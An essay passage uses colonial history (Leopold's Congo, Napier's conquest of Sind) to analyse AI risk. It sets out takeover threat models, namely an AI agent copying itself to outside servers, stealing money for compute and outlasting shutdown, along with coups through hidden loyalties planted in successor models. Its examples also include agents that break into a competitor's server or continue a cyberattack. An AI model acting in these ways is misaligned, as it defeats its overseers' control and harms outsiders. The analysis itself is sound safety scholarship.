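The Congo shows what could happen when agents gave a principal what he asked for. In 1884 and 1885 the European powers and the United States recognized King Leopold II of Belgium as ruler of an enormous territory in central Africa. Leopold, rather than Belgium, owned the colony, and no parliament supervised him there.

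His state claimed all land it considered vacant and, in the early 1890s, the rubber and ivory on it. Villagers had to deliver rubber as a labour tax, and officials earned bonuses on what they collected. Private companies, some with the state as a large shareholder, ran their own concessions in a similar way. When a village fell short, soldiers or company guards flogged people, burned houses and held hostages, often women, until the men brought back rubber. Officers who suspected their soldiers of wasting ammunition on hunting demanded a severed hand for each cartridge fired, and some soldiers cut hands from living people to make up the number. Because nobody had counted the population beforehand, estimates of its decline range from about one million to ten million. Much of the loss came from hunger and disease.

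Leopold denied ordering cruelty and blamed individual agents. He may well never have told anybody to cut off a hand, but he wanted rubber at almost no cost, and the bonuses paid men for getting it. An official who met his quota was doing his job, so a telegraph at every river station would have brought Leopold more rubber and done nothing for the Congolese.

Leopold finally lost the colony because of a campaign by people he did not employ. George Washington Williams, a Black American historian who had travelled up the river, published an open letter accusing him in 1890. Around the end of the decade E. D. Morel, a clerk with the Liverpool shipping line that carried the Congo trade, noticed that ships arrived in Antwerp full of rubber and ivory and went back mostly with guns, ammunition and officers. Since hardly any goods were going out to pay for what came in, he concluded that the labour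 must be forced. The House of Commons debated the matter in 1903. The British consul Roger Casement then went upriver and collected testimony from Congolese witnesses, and the government published his report in early 1904. Morel founded the Congo Reform Association that year. Missionaries, above all Alice Seeley Harris, supplied photographs of mutilated people, which the campaigners showed at public meetings. In 1905 a commission of inquiry that Leopold himself had appointed confirmed much of what his critics had said. Belgium annexed the colony in 1908.

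In the terms of the example above, the campaign reduced Leopold's 6 by making the atrocities expensive to the king and embarrassing to Belgium, but there is little sign that it raised his *w*. Reducing the 6 is a different way of protecting outsiders from a principal who does not care about them, but it is slow and depends on witnesses outside the chain of command. Eighteen years passed between Williams's letter and the annexation. Belgium agreed to pay the king 50 million francs in thanks for his sacrifices, and forced labour in the Congo continued after his death.

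### Ordered harm, reckless delegation and ratified overreach

Even if colonial harm fell mainly on outsiders, only some of it counts as misuse, depending on what the principal had decided before the harm took place.

In *ordered harm*, the principal directs the harmful act. Leopold's use of forced labour belongs here because, although his goal was revenue, he chose forced labour as the means. The AI counterpart is misuse in the strict sense, as when a fraudster tells an agent to send out false invoices.

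In *reckless delegation* the principal sets a goal, knows that the agent may well hurt outsiders in reaching it, and takes too little care to prevent this. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) makes the usual distinction between recklessness and negligence. Somebody who knowingly drives with bad brakes is reckless, while somebody who has never had the brakes checked is negligent. Bismarck was reckless in July 1885, when he encouraged Peters's company to go on taking land. On the most charitable view of Leopold, he was reckless about the severed hands, although he could hardly plead ignorance after Williams's letter. Suppose a lender now tells an AI agent to recover overdue debts and sets no limits, knowing that earlier versions have threatened debtors' relatives. If the agent makes threats, much of the blame is the lender's, though "misuse" is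 slightly the wrong word because he didn't ask for them.

Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers of AI agents must test them extensively to avoid negligence, because the agents' behaviour is harder to predict than that of most products. Once a developer has the results, it can no longer claim ignorance and must decide how much risk is acceptable. They treat this decision as weighing, among other things, the effort of prevention against the size of the possible harm. Counting outsiders' losses at a twentieth of everyone else's would change the result.

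In *ratified overreach*, the principal neither ordered the act nor knowingly risked it, but learns of it afterwards and keeps the proceeds. Sind is close to a pure case. Or suppose a company asks an AI agent to study its market. The agent breaks into a competitor's server and copies the customer list, and a manager finds out and uses the list. Nobody directed the break-in, so when it happened it was misalignment relative to the company's instructions, not misuse. The manager commits a wrong of her own by using the list, and what she owes the competitor is partly a legal matter, but her decision cannot have caused the earlier break-in.

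A principal who approves an agent's harmful act afterwards can cause the next one. If she sends the same agent out again with the same instructions, she knows what it may do, and her second assignment is reckless delegation. German policy in East Africa followed this course in less than a year, between Peters's first voyage and Bismarck's encouragement in July 1885.

These categories of harm need different remedies. Screening out malicious users, or training a model to refuse harmful requests, works against harm that someone ordered. It would not help in the manager's case, because the manager's request was innocent. In that case, the company has to give up what its agent took. The East India Company's directors demanded this in the case of Sind, but the British government declined to do it.

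### Loyalty to one party and harm to another

In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2024) describe alignment as a relationship among four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. They argue that much writing about alignment leaves too much out because it assumes one AI and one person or group. On their account, a system is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, and they list six ways this can happen. An AI can favour itself over the user or over society, the user over society, or the developer over the user or over society. It can also favour society over the user, for example by restricting people too much in the name of national security.

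On this view, an agent can be misaligned because it serves its user faithfully. An official who filled his rubber quota favoured Leopold at the expense of the Congolese, just as an AI agent that helps its user dominate other people favours the user at the expense of society. Gabriel and colleagues say that assistants should be "loyal but not too loyal". They worry particularly about harm to non-users that is spread so thinly that nobody notices it. They also think developers have commercial reasons to please users first, since users choose the product.

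The same account is a problem for the loyal-agent reading because it sets a demanding standard for loyalty. An assistant is aligned, on this account, when it benefits the user at the user's request and in the way the user expects. It should avoid surprising the user and check before doing anything unexpected. Napier may have benefited Britain, but the cabinet had not asked for Sind and was shocked by its conquest. By this standard he was misaligned with his government as well as harmful to the people of Sind. The Congo official who met his quota was loyal, but most of the famous conquerors who acted without orders were not. The loyal-agent reading is therefore strongest for the conquests that were ordered, which are not the ones that suggested the analogy.

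The colonized do not fit easily into the four-party account either. They were neither users nor developers, so they would have to belong to society. Gabriel and colleagues say that society includes non-users and many different groups, but somebody still has to decide whose interests count when society sets the limits. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as favouring broad bounds set by society, with user choice inside them. Victorian society also set bounds on what British officers could do, but the people of Sind had no part in setting them. An AI agent could likewise respect every limit its home country imposes and still do serious harm to people elsewhere.

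### The failed conquests missing from the record

The most serious objection to the loyal-agent reading is to its claim that principals had little to fear. If governments tended to reject the conquests that put them in danger, those cases dropped out of Anderson's data, and the remaining cases make governments look safer from their own officers than they were.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that officers attempt 100 unauthorized conquests, half of them safe for the capital and half dangerous. The capital keeps 40 of the safe ones and 10 of the dangerous ones. A historian who counts only completed acquisitions finds that a fifth were dangerous, although half of the attempts were. Anderson classes eleven of his 55 inadvertent acquisitions as risky, which is also a fifth. Nobody knows how many actual attempts there were, or how many were dangerous.

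*Inadvertent Expansion* calls an acquisition risky if the land belonged to another great power or its ally, lay next to a great power's borders, belonged to a regional power, or was covered by an earlier agreement with a great power. Of the risky acquisitions, 9 percent were inadvertent, against 32 percent of the others. Adjusting for the year, distance and other factors narrows the gap to 14 percentage points, and controlling for sub-Saharan Africa makes it statistically insignificant. These figures compare conquests the capital ordered with conquests it did not, but the capital kept all of them, so the figures cannot show how often it rejected one.

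The cases in which governments refused acquisitions are better evidence for the objection. Anderson compared five acquisitions that governments accepted with five that they refused. Russia returned the Ili region to China in 1881, after occupying it for nearly ten years, because it feared a war. France returned Tonkin, in northern Vietnam, in 1874 out of concern about Germany and Britain. Italy refused the port of Fiume after the First World War because of the likely reaction of France, Britain and especially the United States. Anderson chose these cases for comparison, so they do not show how often governments refused, but in all five refusals the government saw a serious danger to itself.

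Governments could also misjudge the danger. When a French officer seized Tonkin again in 1882 and 1883, Paris played down the chance that China would intervene and this time kept the territory. *Inadvertent Expansion* reports that this led to war with China.

Dan Altman and Melissa Lee, whose later data include failed attempts, found that about one in five attempted conquests since 1950 may have involved an army acting without orders from its civilian superiors. This is close to Anderson's 22 percent, which is weak evidence that his figure is not purely a result of counting only successes. The evidence is weak because the later cases mostly involve small states and disputes over a few villages or islands.

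The objection does show that overreaching officers could harm the governments they served. Some brought their countries close to war with a great power, and many of those governments escaped only because they could still give the land back. But the objection does not make the outsiders' position look any better, because their losses are missing from the data too. The 258 cases exclude the villages that Peters burned in 1889 and 1890, since Germany gained no territory there. Companies that use AI agents may also find it harder to undo the damage than those governments did. A government could return a province, but a company cannot take back somebody's private records once its agent has published them.

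## The view that the analogy shows governments losing control

On the rival view, the same conquests show governments losing control of their officers. A government controls its officers to the extent that what they do depends on what it decides. If it would have forbidden a conquest that happens anyway, it has lost control, whoever gets hurt. Suppose a bank forbids its traders to stake more than a million pounds, and one of them stakes a hundred million. Even if the bet makes money, the bank's controls have failed just as badly as if the bet had ruined it, and a sensible owner would want to know why before that trader placed another.

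On this view, colonial governments had lost control of their officers, and they benefited because of luck or what the officers happened to want. The conquest of Sind, though outside Africa, is an especially useful case because the prime minister and one of his colleagues both described how little say they had in it.

### The conquest of Sind

In a treaty of 1832, Britain and the ameers, the princes who jointly ruled Sind, promised never to look on each other's possessions "with the eye of covetousness". The ameers opened the river Indus to British trade. Britain later wanted a route for its invasion of Afghanistan, and in 1839 it forced a new treaty on the ameers. British troops moved in, and the ameers had to pay three lakh (300,000) rupees a year towards the troops' upkeep. Much of this history comes from Hansard's *The Ameers of Scinde*, the record of a February 1844 Commons debate in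 which Lord Ashley pleaded for the princes, who were by then prisoners in India.

In January 1842 Afghan forces destroyed a British army retreating from Kabul. Lord Ellenborough, who became governor-general soon afterwards, proclaimed on 1 October that his government was "content with the limits nature appears to have assigned its empire", but on 4 November he demanded land from the ameers of Sinde. Hansard records that Lord John Russell, the Whig leader, later contrasted the proclamation with the news of Napier's conquests. *Affairs of Sinde*, a pamphlet published against the conquest in 1844, blames the reversal on "incessant reports" from Ellenborough's political officers that the ameers were plotting. One of the main pieces of evidence for this was a letter that several British officials thought was not genuine.

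Napier had taken command in Sind that autumn, knowing neither the country nor its languages. The Victorian Web's *General Charles Napier*, an extract from a biography of the explorer Richard Burton, reports that he despised the East India Company's directors as "a parcel of shopkeepers" but had no money and three daughters to provide for. In October he wrote that "we only want a fair pretext to coerce the Ameers". In the journal entry where he admitted that Britain had no right to Sind, he went on to call the coming seizure a "very advantageous, useful, humane piece of rascality".

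Before the new treaty took effect, Napier occupied land that the ameers had not yet finally ceded, destroyed a fortress in the desert and marched on their capital, Hyderabad. Major James Outram, the British political agent, urged him to hold back. According to Lord Jocelyn, who spoke for the ameers in the Commons, they signed the treaty on 12 February 1843 but said they could no longer restrain their Baluchi soldiers. Some of these soldiers attacked Outram's residency.

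The battle at Miani followed on 17 February, or the 18th in Anderson's account. Peel later told Parliament that no more than 2,000 men had fought there on the British side against 25,000, which are much longer odds than Anderson gives. Napier had 193 wounded in addition to his dead. On 24 March he won again at Dubba, near Hyderabad, with about 270 British and 5,000 Sindhi casualties, according to the Victorian Web extract. Across the two battles, Napier's army had over 500 killed and wounded and its opponents had about 11,000, though the larger figure is a sum of round numbers.

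In a popular story, Napier announced his victory with one Latin word, "Peccavi", meaning "I have sinned". A review of Huttenback's *British Relations with Sind 1799–1843* (2007) finds no record that Napier wrote it and repeats the claim that a schoolgirl, Catherine Winkworth, made up the pun. Napier's actual dispatch to Ellenborough was unrepentant: "my conscience acquits me of the blood which has been shed".

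### How helpless was the cabinet?

Ministers had a little warning. Days before the battle of Miani, a member of the Commons asked Peel about the "coercive measures" against the ameers that the last mail from India had reported as likely. Peel replied that the ameers were accused of breaking the treaty of 1839 (Hansard, also under the heading *The Ameers of Scinde*). No order he sent that day could have reached Napier before the battle.

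After the news arrived, Peel privately called the affair "disgraceful to the character of this country". But *Inadvertent Expansion* also quotes him as saying that time, distance and the course of events might have left the government "no alternative but to maintain the occupation of Scinde". Gladstone remembered the cabinet as "powerless".

In public the government behaved as though nothing had gone wrong. The Queen's speech of 1844, printed in The London Gazette, announced the annexation and praised the "skill and gallantry" of the commander. Peel then asked the Commons to thank Napier and his army. In his speech, recorded in Hansard's *Vote of Thanks to Sir Charles Napier*, he set aside the policy of the war and commended the soldiers for "obedience to lawful authority". He later said that Napier deserved thanks chiefly for giving battle "on his own responsibility", against advice. The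 motion passed by 164 votes to 9.

It is doubtful that Napier disobeyed anyone in India. Peel told the House that Napier had acted on Ellenborough's instructions and with his authority "within certain limits". Jocelyn, who hated the conquest, said that Napier had only carried out his orders. In November 1842 Ellenborough had threatened to confiscate all the possessions of any ameer who committed an open act of hostility, and he later annexed the province himself. The chain of command therefore broke mainly between London and India. The conquest still counts as inadvertent in Anderson's sense, because nobody in the cabinet had authorized it.

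Gladstone's "powerless" is also too strong. Ashley's motion in February 1844 asked for the ameers' release and for the return of their estates or a fair equivalent. Peel answered that the House should not lay down a rule for officials 5,000 miles away "in total ignorance of what may have intervened", and that the ameers would plot against Britain if they went home. Ashley asked what had become of the "great controlling power of the House" over the government's officers. His motion lost by 202 votes to 68, with both Peel and Gladstone voting against it. During the debate another member, Joseph Hume, called the Company's directors "a perfect cipher on political matters". Two months later those directors used their legal power of recall to remove Ellenborough from his post.

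So the government could still have freed the ameers or given Sind back, but it decided not to. It had wanted Napier never to conquer Sind, and it could no longer choose that outcome.

### Refusing beforehand and keeping afterwards

Peel's cabinet would have forbidden this conquest beforehand, yet kept it once it was done. Pressures to ratify it, such as public feeling and national honour, explain part of this apparent inconsistency. But a government under no such pressure could do the same, simply because the risk of attempting the conquest had passed.

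Take the invented conquest from the last section, which brings the government a gain of 6, and suppose that the government gives the inhabitants' losses no weight at all. Suppose also that the attempt carries a 20 percent chance of starting a war that would cost the government 60. Beforehand the conquest is worth

6 − (0.2 × 60) = −6

to the government, which would therefore refuse. The officer goes ahead without asking. Four times out of five there is no war, and the capital learns that it can have a province worth 6 with no danger attached. It keeps the province. The government has the same values as before and has reasoned correctly both times.

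The calculation is different for the officer. If success is worth 1 to him in promotion and prize money, and a war would mean a loss of 2, the attempt is worth 1 − (0.2 × 2) = 0.6, so he has good reason to try. Most of the possible loss falls on the government. Officers did take personal risks, and Napier spent much of the battle at Miani within a few yards of the enemy. But he could lose only his life and reputation, while Britain could lose an army and perhaps much more. The directors, who had called the war "uncalled-for, impolitic, and unjust", awarded him £60,000 in silver for winning it, according to the Victorian Web extract.

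A second lost army in Sind, so soon after Kabul, might have convinced Indian rulers that British power was failing. In the February debates Peel said that a defeat would have had "the most serious consequences", and mentioned signs that Nepal, Gwalior and Bundelkhand, with their large armies, might attack. Russell thought it would have weakened British power in India "to an extent fearful to contemplate". The victory reduced this danger. Anderson judges that keeping Sind carried very little geopolitical risk, since Napier had decisively beaten its rulers and no other strong state had a major interest in the area. After four years of British rule, a speaker recorded in Hansard mentioned only one serious disturbance, which Napier put down in fifty-four hours.

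Peel denied that Napier had been rash, arguing that the enemy would have cut off Napier's army if he had delayed one more day or tried to retreat. That may be true of the day of the battle, but the army was in that position because Napier had marched it towards Hyderabad over Outram's objections. Peel's defence does not address the risk Napier took by making that march.

A government that judges each success separately will never notice how much the gambles lose overall. Out of ten attempts like the invented one, eight should gain 6 each, or 48 in all. The other two should each gain a province worth 6 but start a war that loses 60, for a combined loss of 108. The government therefore loses 60 over the ten attempts, even though it was right to keep what it gained each time. It could try to stop the gambling by refusing even the lucky conquests. Each refusal would lose it 6 at once and save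 an expected 6 for every later attempt it deterred, so refusing is worthwhile only if it deters more than one. But the cabinet that refuses bears the loss, while the savings may go to its successors.

Sind may not even have been worth having. Jocelyn quoted an estimate that the province brought in 40 lakh of rupees a year and cost 80, and Hume thought the army there cost four times the revenue. Both men opposed the annexation, so their figures may be slanted. Suppose that keeping a province leaves the government worse off by 2, and that giving it up would leave it worse off by 5 because of lost prestige. The government will keep the province, but will still be worse off than if its officer had never taken it. Gladstone's remark that keeping Sind was the lesser mischief describes a choice of this sort. On the loyal-agent reading, ratification is a sign that the officer gave his government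 something it wanted, but in a case like this the government ratifies the conquest to avoid a larger loss.

### What officers still needed from home

All this makes a good case that governments lost control of particular decisions. Takeover requires much more, and officers like Napier were badly placed to attempt it because they depended on the people whose authority they had exceeded.

Napier needed supplies and pay for his army. If Jocelyn's figures were roughly right, Sind could not have paid for its own occupation, and Napier could not have held it for long without money from the rest of British India. Only about 500 of his men at Miani were European. The others were Indian soldiers employed by the Company, who had no obvious reason to side with him against it. His rewards also came from his superiors, including the thanks of Parliament, the silver and his appointment as governor of Sind.

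Napier also needed recognition, because he could occupy Sind by himself but could not make it British. Sir John Hobhouse, the minister responsible for India, later explained in Hansard's *The Province of Scinde* that the Company held the province "in trust for the Crown", and that Ellenborough had entrusted its government to Napier. When a government refused a conquest, the officer had to hand it back or manage without that government's support. *Inadvertent Expansion* gives the example of Joseph Galliéni, who annexed territory in Senegal for France in 1881. The French government rejected the annexation because it disliked the terms of his treaty.

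In Hawaii, the people on the spot had their own resources. An American diplomat helped bring about a coup there in 1893, but the incoming president, Grover Cleveland, declined to annex the islands. The men who had seized power were mostly local residents, many of them wealthy. They declared a republic and governed it until the United States annexed Hawaii in 1898. Cleveland's refusal did not remove them because they did not need American money or troops to stay in power. But they are poor examples of disobedient agents, because most of them had never worked for the American government.

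Whether a principal has lost power, rather than just one decision, depends on what it can do next. After the conquest of Sind, the authorities at home could still dismiss the people responsible, cut off their money and refuse the next conquest, and they did dismiss Ellenborough. In a takeover, the principal could try these measures, but they would have no effect.

Peel came close to saying that the government was losing so many decisions in succession in India that it would end up with no power at all. He told the Commons that Parliament could pass laws forbidding governors-general to conquer territory, but that when "civilization and barbarism come into contact" an "uncontrolable principle" was at work. This argument was useful to him because, as prime minister, he was defending the conquest of Sind, which he deplored. Russell objected that suspending the ordinary law of nations in Sind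 would "overthrow all moral control". John Arthur Roebuck, the member for Bath, predicted that the Punjab would be next. Russell saw no reason to expect this, but Britain annexed the Punjab in 1849.

A country can evidently acquire much of an empire in this way without ever deciding to acquire the whole. But Parliament kept its power over Britain, and even over India. After the rebellion of 1857, it ended the East India Company's rule and put India directly under the Crown. The Company had conquered most of the subcontinent but lacked the means to resist Parliament.

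### An AI that needs nothing from its principal

Someone who fears AI takeover can reply that an AI might not depend on its principal in these ways. Napier's army needed a treasury to fund it. If an AI agent copied itself onto computers its developer did not control, then earned or stole enough money to rent more, it would have its own supplies and no need for promotion. It might not need recognition either. An officer may gain little from a province that the capital refuses to annex, but an AI could spend stolen money on computing power without anyone's approval.

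Those in charge might also come to depend on their agents. The directors could recall Ellenborough because somebody else could do his job. But if a company lets AI agents run its accounts, servers and security for years, it may have nobody left who can take over from them. It would still have the legal right to shut them down, but the company might not survive if it did.

Such an AI may be possible, but anyone who makes this reply can no longer rely on the colonial evidence that made the analogy attractive. Apart from the few officers who rebelled outright, the people who conquered without orders still needed their governments, which helps to explain why those governments lost particular decisions without losing control altogether. An AI without that need differs from these people in the respect that matters for takeover, so the colonial record gives no evidence about what it would do or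 how likely anyone is to build it. That evidence has to come from AI systems themselves, for example from tests of whether an agent can obtain money and computing power without help and keep running after its operator tries to stop it.

The same limit applies to reassuring readings of the record. Napier never turned his army on Calcutta or London, but he couldn't have paid his soldiers if he had, so his loyalty is no guide to how an agent that could fund itself would behave.

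## The view that most of humanity stands where the colonized stood

The people of Sind lost their country regardless of whether Napier was a loyal servant who had exceeded his orders or a general whom London could not control. On a third reading of the analogy, most people alive today have about as little say over advanced AI as the Sindhis had over Napier, so they could lose whether or not the AI obeys its principals.

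This reading is easily confused with another comparison, in which AI is a conquering empire and humanity is the conquered people. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* draws that comparison with the Scramble for Africa, in which European states divided the continent among themselves by negotiation. They drew borders with little regard for African institutions and took labour and resources for their own industries. On the paper's view, a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would stand in the same position towards every living thing on Earth.

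That comparison puts Peters and Bismarck on the same side, as part of the Europe that took Africa, while the officer analogy treats them as separate parties. In the officer analogy, Peters corresponds to the AI agent. Bismarck, who learned of ten treaties he had never ordered and had to decide whether to keep them, corresponds to the developer. The conquest analogy has no place for that decision, because it counts the people who train an AI, pay for its computers and choose its instructions among the conquered, and so assumes that they have already lost control. The same essay also likens AI to the East India Company, in a passage that leaves out Parliament, which eventually ended the Company's rule.

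The third reading keeps the principals in the picture and points out how few of them there are.

### Who is a principal of a frontier AI?

Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and each is a principal in a small way. A user can tell an AI to write a letter or book a flight, but she cannot decide what its developer trains it to value, whose orders it follows when principals disagree, or whether the company builds a more dangerous successor. Executives and directors at a handful of companies make those decisions, under some pressure from staff, investors and a few governments.

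*Extreme power concentration*, published by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, argues that once the economy, government and military run on AI systems, the goals of those systems will become the main force shaping the future. If a few people choose those goals, they could end up making all the important decisions, even if nobody abolishes elections. In an interview with the charity, the researcher Rose Hadshar imagines a country where the candidate who promises the nicest handouts wins, and voters go along because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and influences what people believe.

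But people can have no say without being in the position of the colonized. Most adults in Britain could not vote in 1843. A Lancashire mill worker had no more influence over Napier than a farmer on the Indus did, yet the conquest of Sind did her very little harm. The third reading therefore also depends on the claim that the harm will reach most of the people who have no say.

This claim is false for much of the harm that AI agents do. An agent that copies a competitor's customer list hurts one company and its customers, and the loyal-agent reading describes that well enough. The claim is much more plausible for a takeover, whether the AI takes power for itself or for a small group of people. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales treats the second case as a possible form of human disempowerment, since a group that seized power with AI would disempower all other humans.

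### How a small group could take power with loyal AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that the risk of a coup using AI should be taken seriously in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They are concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

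They argue that coups are difficult now because even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, and in established democracies soldiers generally do. An AI workforce could replace all of them and obey one person.

This could happen openly. Suppose that during a crisis with a rival power, an army buys robots to replace its soldiers. The manufacturer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first when they conflict. Some of the robots will then carry out illegal orders.

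It could also happen in secret. The chief executive of an AI company might instruct the AI systems that do its research to give the next generation a hidden loyalty to him. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, and eventually the army would buy a system that had it. Researchers have built models that hide a goal until a trigger appears, though hiding a loyalty from military testers would be much harder.

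Finally, a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of an AI as efficient as the human brain. A plotter with that much help in strategy and hacking might not need his own automated army, because he could take over someone else's. The army would not have to be fully automated, either. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because the plotters kept the other forces from intervening.

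In such a coup, the AI does what the plotter wants. This is misuse, so Leopold's Congo is a closer precedent than Napier's conquest. The coup also reduces the number of principals, because directors, legislators and voters who previously had some control over the AI become outsiders. The new ruler could then replace even the people who helped him.

A coup in one country would not by itself put most of humanity where the colonized stood. Forethought argues that very fast progress in AI might give the leading country extreme dominance over all others, so that whoever seized that country would effectively control the rest of the world. This is the least certain step, because other countries have nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that analysts disagree about it. Some fear that AI could find an enemy's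 submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts, even by a superintelligence.

Forethought recommends training AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, having independent auditors look for hidden loyalties, and sharing the most powerful capabilities among several groups. It also recommends that armies buy from more than one supplier and that no single person command enough AI weapons to stage a coup. These measures would mostly protect citizens of the country that adopts them. One of the more speculative suggestions is to ban fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. The weapons could operate only abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and rogue AI systems. The ban would be a sensible safeguard against a coup, but it would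 not protect people in the other countries where the weapons operated.

### Human and AI rulers compared from outside

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that AI developers face a dilemma over artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that surpasses humans in virtually every cognitive capacity, and call it aligned, in the narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. A misaligned AGI may disempower humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal. The people who control an aligned AGI may use it to subjugate everyone else. They also argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse easier, although in principle some approaches would not.

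One objection to the first half of the dilemma is that an AI could achieve most goals with a moderate amount of power, and that disempowering humanity would take a lot of effort. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that it might take a vastly superior AI very little effort, and that an AI with an open-ended goal could always use more resources. They acknowledge that settling the matter would require extensive empirical evidence.

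If they are right about the dilemma, succeeding at alignment in this narrow sense may only replace one possible ruler with another, and an outsider would want to know which is worse. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he presents as a rough research note, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking the human would be worse. Humans evolved in conditions where selfishness and cruelty were often advantageous. Developers can choose what to reward in training and can monitor an AI far more closely than any society monitors its members. Davidson therefore expects AI systems to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person does.

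Neither ruler would be a random choice, however, and an example with invented scores shows why this matters. Suppose that half of all humans would treat their subjects moderately well if they had absolute power, which scores 2, and the other half moderately badly, which scores −2. Their average is 0. Four fifths of possible AIs would score 5 and the rest −10, for an average of

(0.8 × 5) − (0.2 × 10) = 2.

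The AIs have a higher average score, so if willingness to seize power is unrelated to the score, an AI ruler can be expected to be better than a human one. But if only those with negative scores ever seize power, the human ruler scores −2 and the AI ruler −10.

Davidson thinks the link between seizing power and having bad values is fairly weak for AI. An AI would take over mainly because its developers had failed to make it obedient, and they might still have given it decent values. He thinks the link could be very strong for humans, since people who seize absolute power are likely to be self-obsessed and callous. They may also be vengeful or sadistic, which he considers less likely in an AI.

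The weak point of this argument is its evidence about AI values, which comes largely from chatbots trained to be helpful and harmless. Davidson warns that future systems will spend much more of their training on automatically graded tasks, which reward getting things done. He was also writing in January 2025, and the models CSIRO describes give reason to be less confident. They continued a cyberattack after finding evidence that the target might be real, which showed little concern for outsiders, though no cruelty.

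Davidson's critics focus on whether humanity would survive. In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter argues that almost no competent human wants humanity to die out, whereas an AI that has taken over has goals nobody intended, and many such goals would lead to extinction. Another replies that no human has ever had as much power as a human takeover would give. This commenter argues that past conquerors often spared people because they needed their cooperation, and that without that need a Hitler might have killed more than 95 percent of humanity.

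The colonial record partly supports the second commenter. Governor Leutwein wanted the Herero to survive as labour, and Leopold could not collect rubber without villagers. That need led to forced labour, but it also gave the rulers a reason to keep people alive. A ruler with an AI workforce would not have that reason. The reply in the discussion is that people also want love, admiration or fear from one another, though the second commenter thinks an AI might supply those too. A human ruler still looks safer on this point, since he would probably want at least his own family or nation to live, but this would do little to protect anybody outside those groups.

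Survival also leaves open the possibility of later change, which extinction would end for everyone. Namibia has been independent since 1990, and Sind is now part of independent Pakistan. The Herero who died in the Omaheke did not live to see Namibia's independence, but their descendants did.

A tyrant's death used to be one of the more dependable sources of change, because some of his heirs and officials wanted a different policy. Forethought suggests that coup leaders could avoid this by leaving AI systems to preserve and pursue their goals far into the future. A living ruler might at least come to regret what he has done or, as Davidson thinks possible, grow kinder once nobody threatens him, but AI systems that carried out his instructions exactly after his death would never revise them.

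Outsiders' prospects also depend on whether they can appeal to people the conqueror does not control. Lord Ashley pleaded for the ameers of Sind in the Commons, and the Congo campaigners could appeal to a British public that ministers had to heed. A ruler with a loyal AI army might be moved by a petition, but nobody could make him act on it. A misaligned AI's response would depend on whatever values it had.

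Outsiders could lose this kind of leverage even if nobody seized power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that as AI replaces human labour and thinking, it can weaken the means by which people control their societies, including voting and consumer choice. Strikes would also stop putting pressure on employers if they no longer needed the workers.

Outsiders might also live under both rulers in turn. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter points out that a plotter has to trust the AI to seize power and cannot easily use humans to check it. If the AI is secretly misaligned, the coup gives it an opportunity to take power for itself. The commenter adds that a coup in which the AI handed power to the plotter would be evidence that alignment was working. But an AI waiting for a better moment might also hand over power, so the plotter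 could not be sure it was aligned.

### Which harms would reach the developers?

Distance protected people in Britain from the war in Sind, since the ameers could not attack London. AI developers have no such protection, since they use the same networks and banks as everyone else and live on the same planet. This is the main reason to doubt that their position is like the metropole's.

Rendall and colleagues make a similar argument about a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence. They describe three dangers. The first two, that a rival gets ahead and that the race leads to war, are familiar from earlier arms races. The third is that humans lose control of the AI altogether, in which case the winner of the race would lose along with everybody else. The European powers that scrambled for Africa ran the first two risks but not the third, and whichever power got there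 first kept the land.

If a misaligned AI took over completely, no metropole would be left. The developers would be among the conquered, and the conquest analogy would fit better than the officer analogy. An engineered pandemic would also reach developers, as would a nuclear war that began because a government had let AI speed up its decisions.

Many lesser harms would spare the people who develop, own or use the AI. If an AI agent publishes the private records of a hospital's patients, the developer may have to pay a fine, but its executives do not lose their privacy. If AI drives down wages, people who own shares in AI companies may gain more than they lose. A government that uses AI to watch the population of a country it occupies does not have to watch its own ministers. An attack on the electricity supply falls in between, because a company's data centre may have generators when the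 town around it has none.

How much protection do outsiders get from the harms that principals share? Suppose a company stands to gain 6 from releasing a new AI, at a 1 percent risk of a disaster. If the disaster would fall only on outsiders, a company that cares nothing for them goes ahead. If it would also destroy the company, at a cost to its owners of 1,000, the release is worth

6 − (0.01 × 1,000) = −4

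and the company holds back. It still cares nothing for outsiders, but they are safer because its own survival is at stake. Colonial governments sometimes behaved like this. Fear of a quarrel with Britain made Germany refuse Peters's second set of claims, which happened to spare the inhabitants German rule.

This protection fails if the company underestimates the danger or is in a race. Suppose a rival is certain to release an equally dangerous AI if the company does not, and only the first release matters. The company then faces the expected loss of 10 whatever it does. Releasing first is worth −4 and holding back is worth −10, so it releases. The rival can reason the same way, even though each would get 0 if both held back.

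An agreement between them would therefore benefit the outsiders as well as both companies, provided each could verify that the other was complying. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States pursue cooperation on AI safety, along with measures of its own, and they see no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence. But two rivals who wanted only to save themselves would have no reason to make their agreement cover harms that neither expects to suffer. The powers that recognized Leopold's rule over the Congo also reached an agreement, but it did nothing to protect the people who lived there.

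## Whether agents who harm outsiders later turn on their own governments

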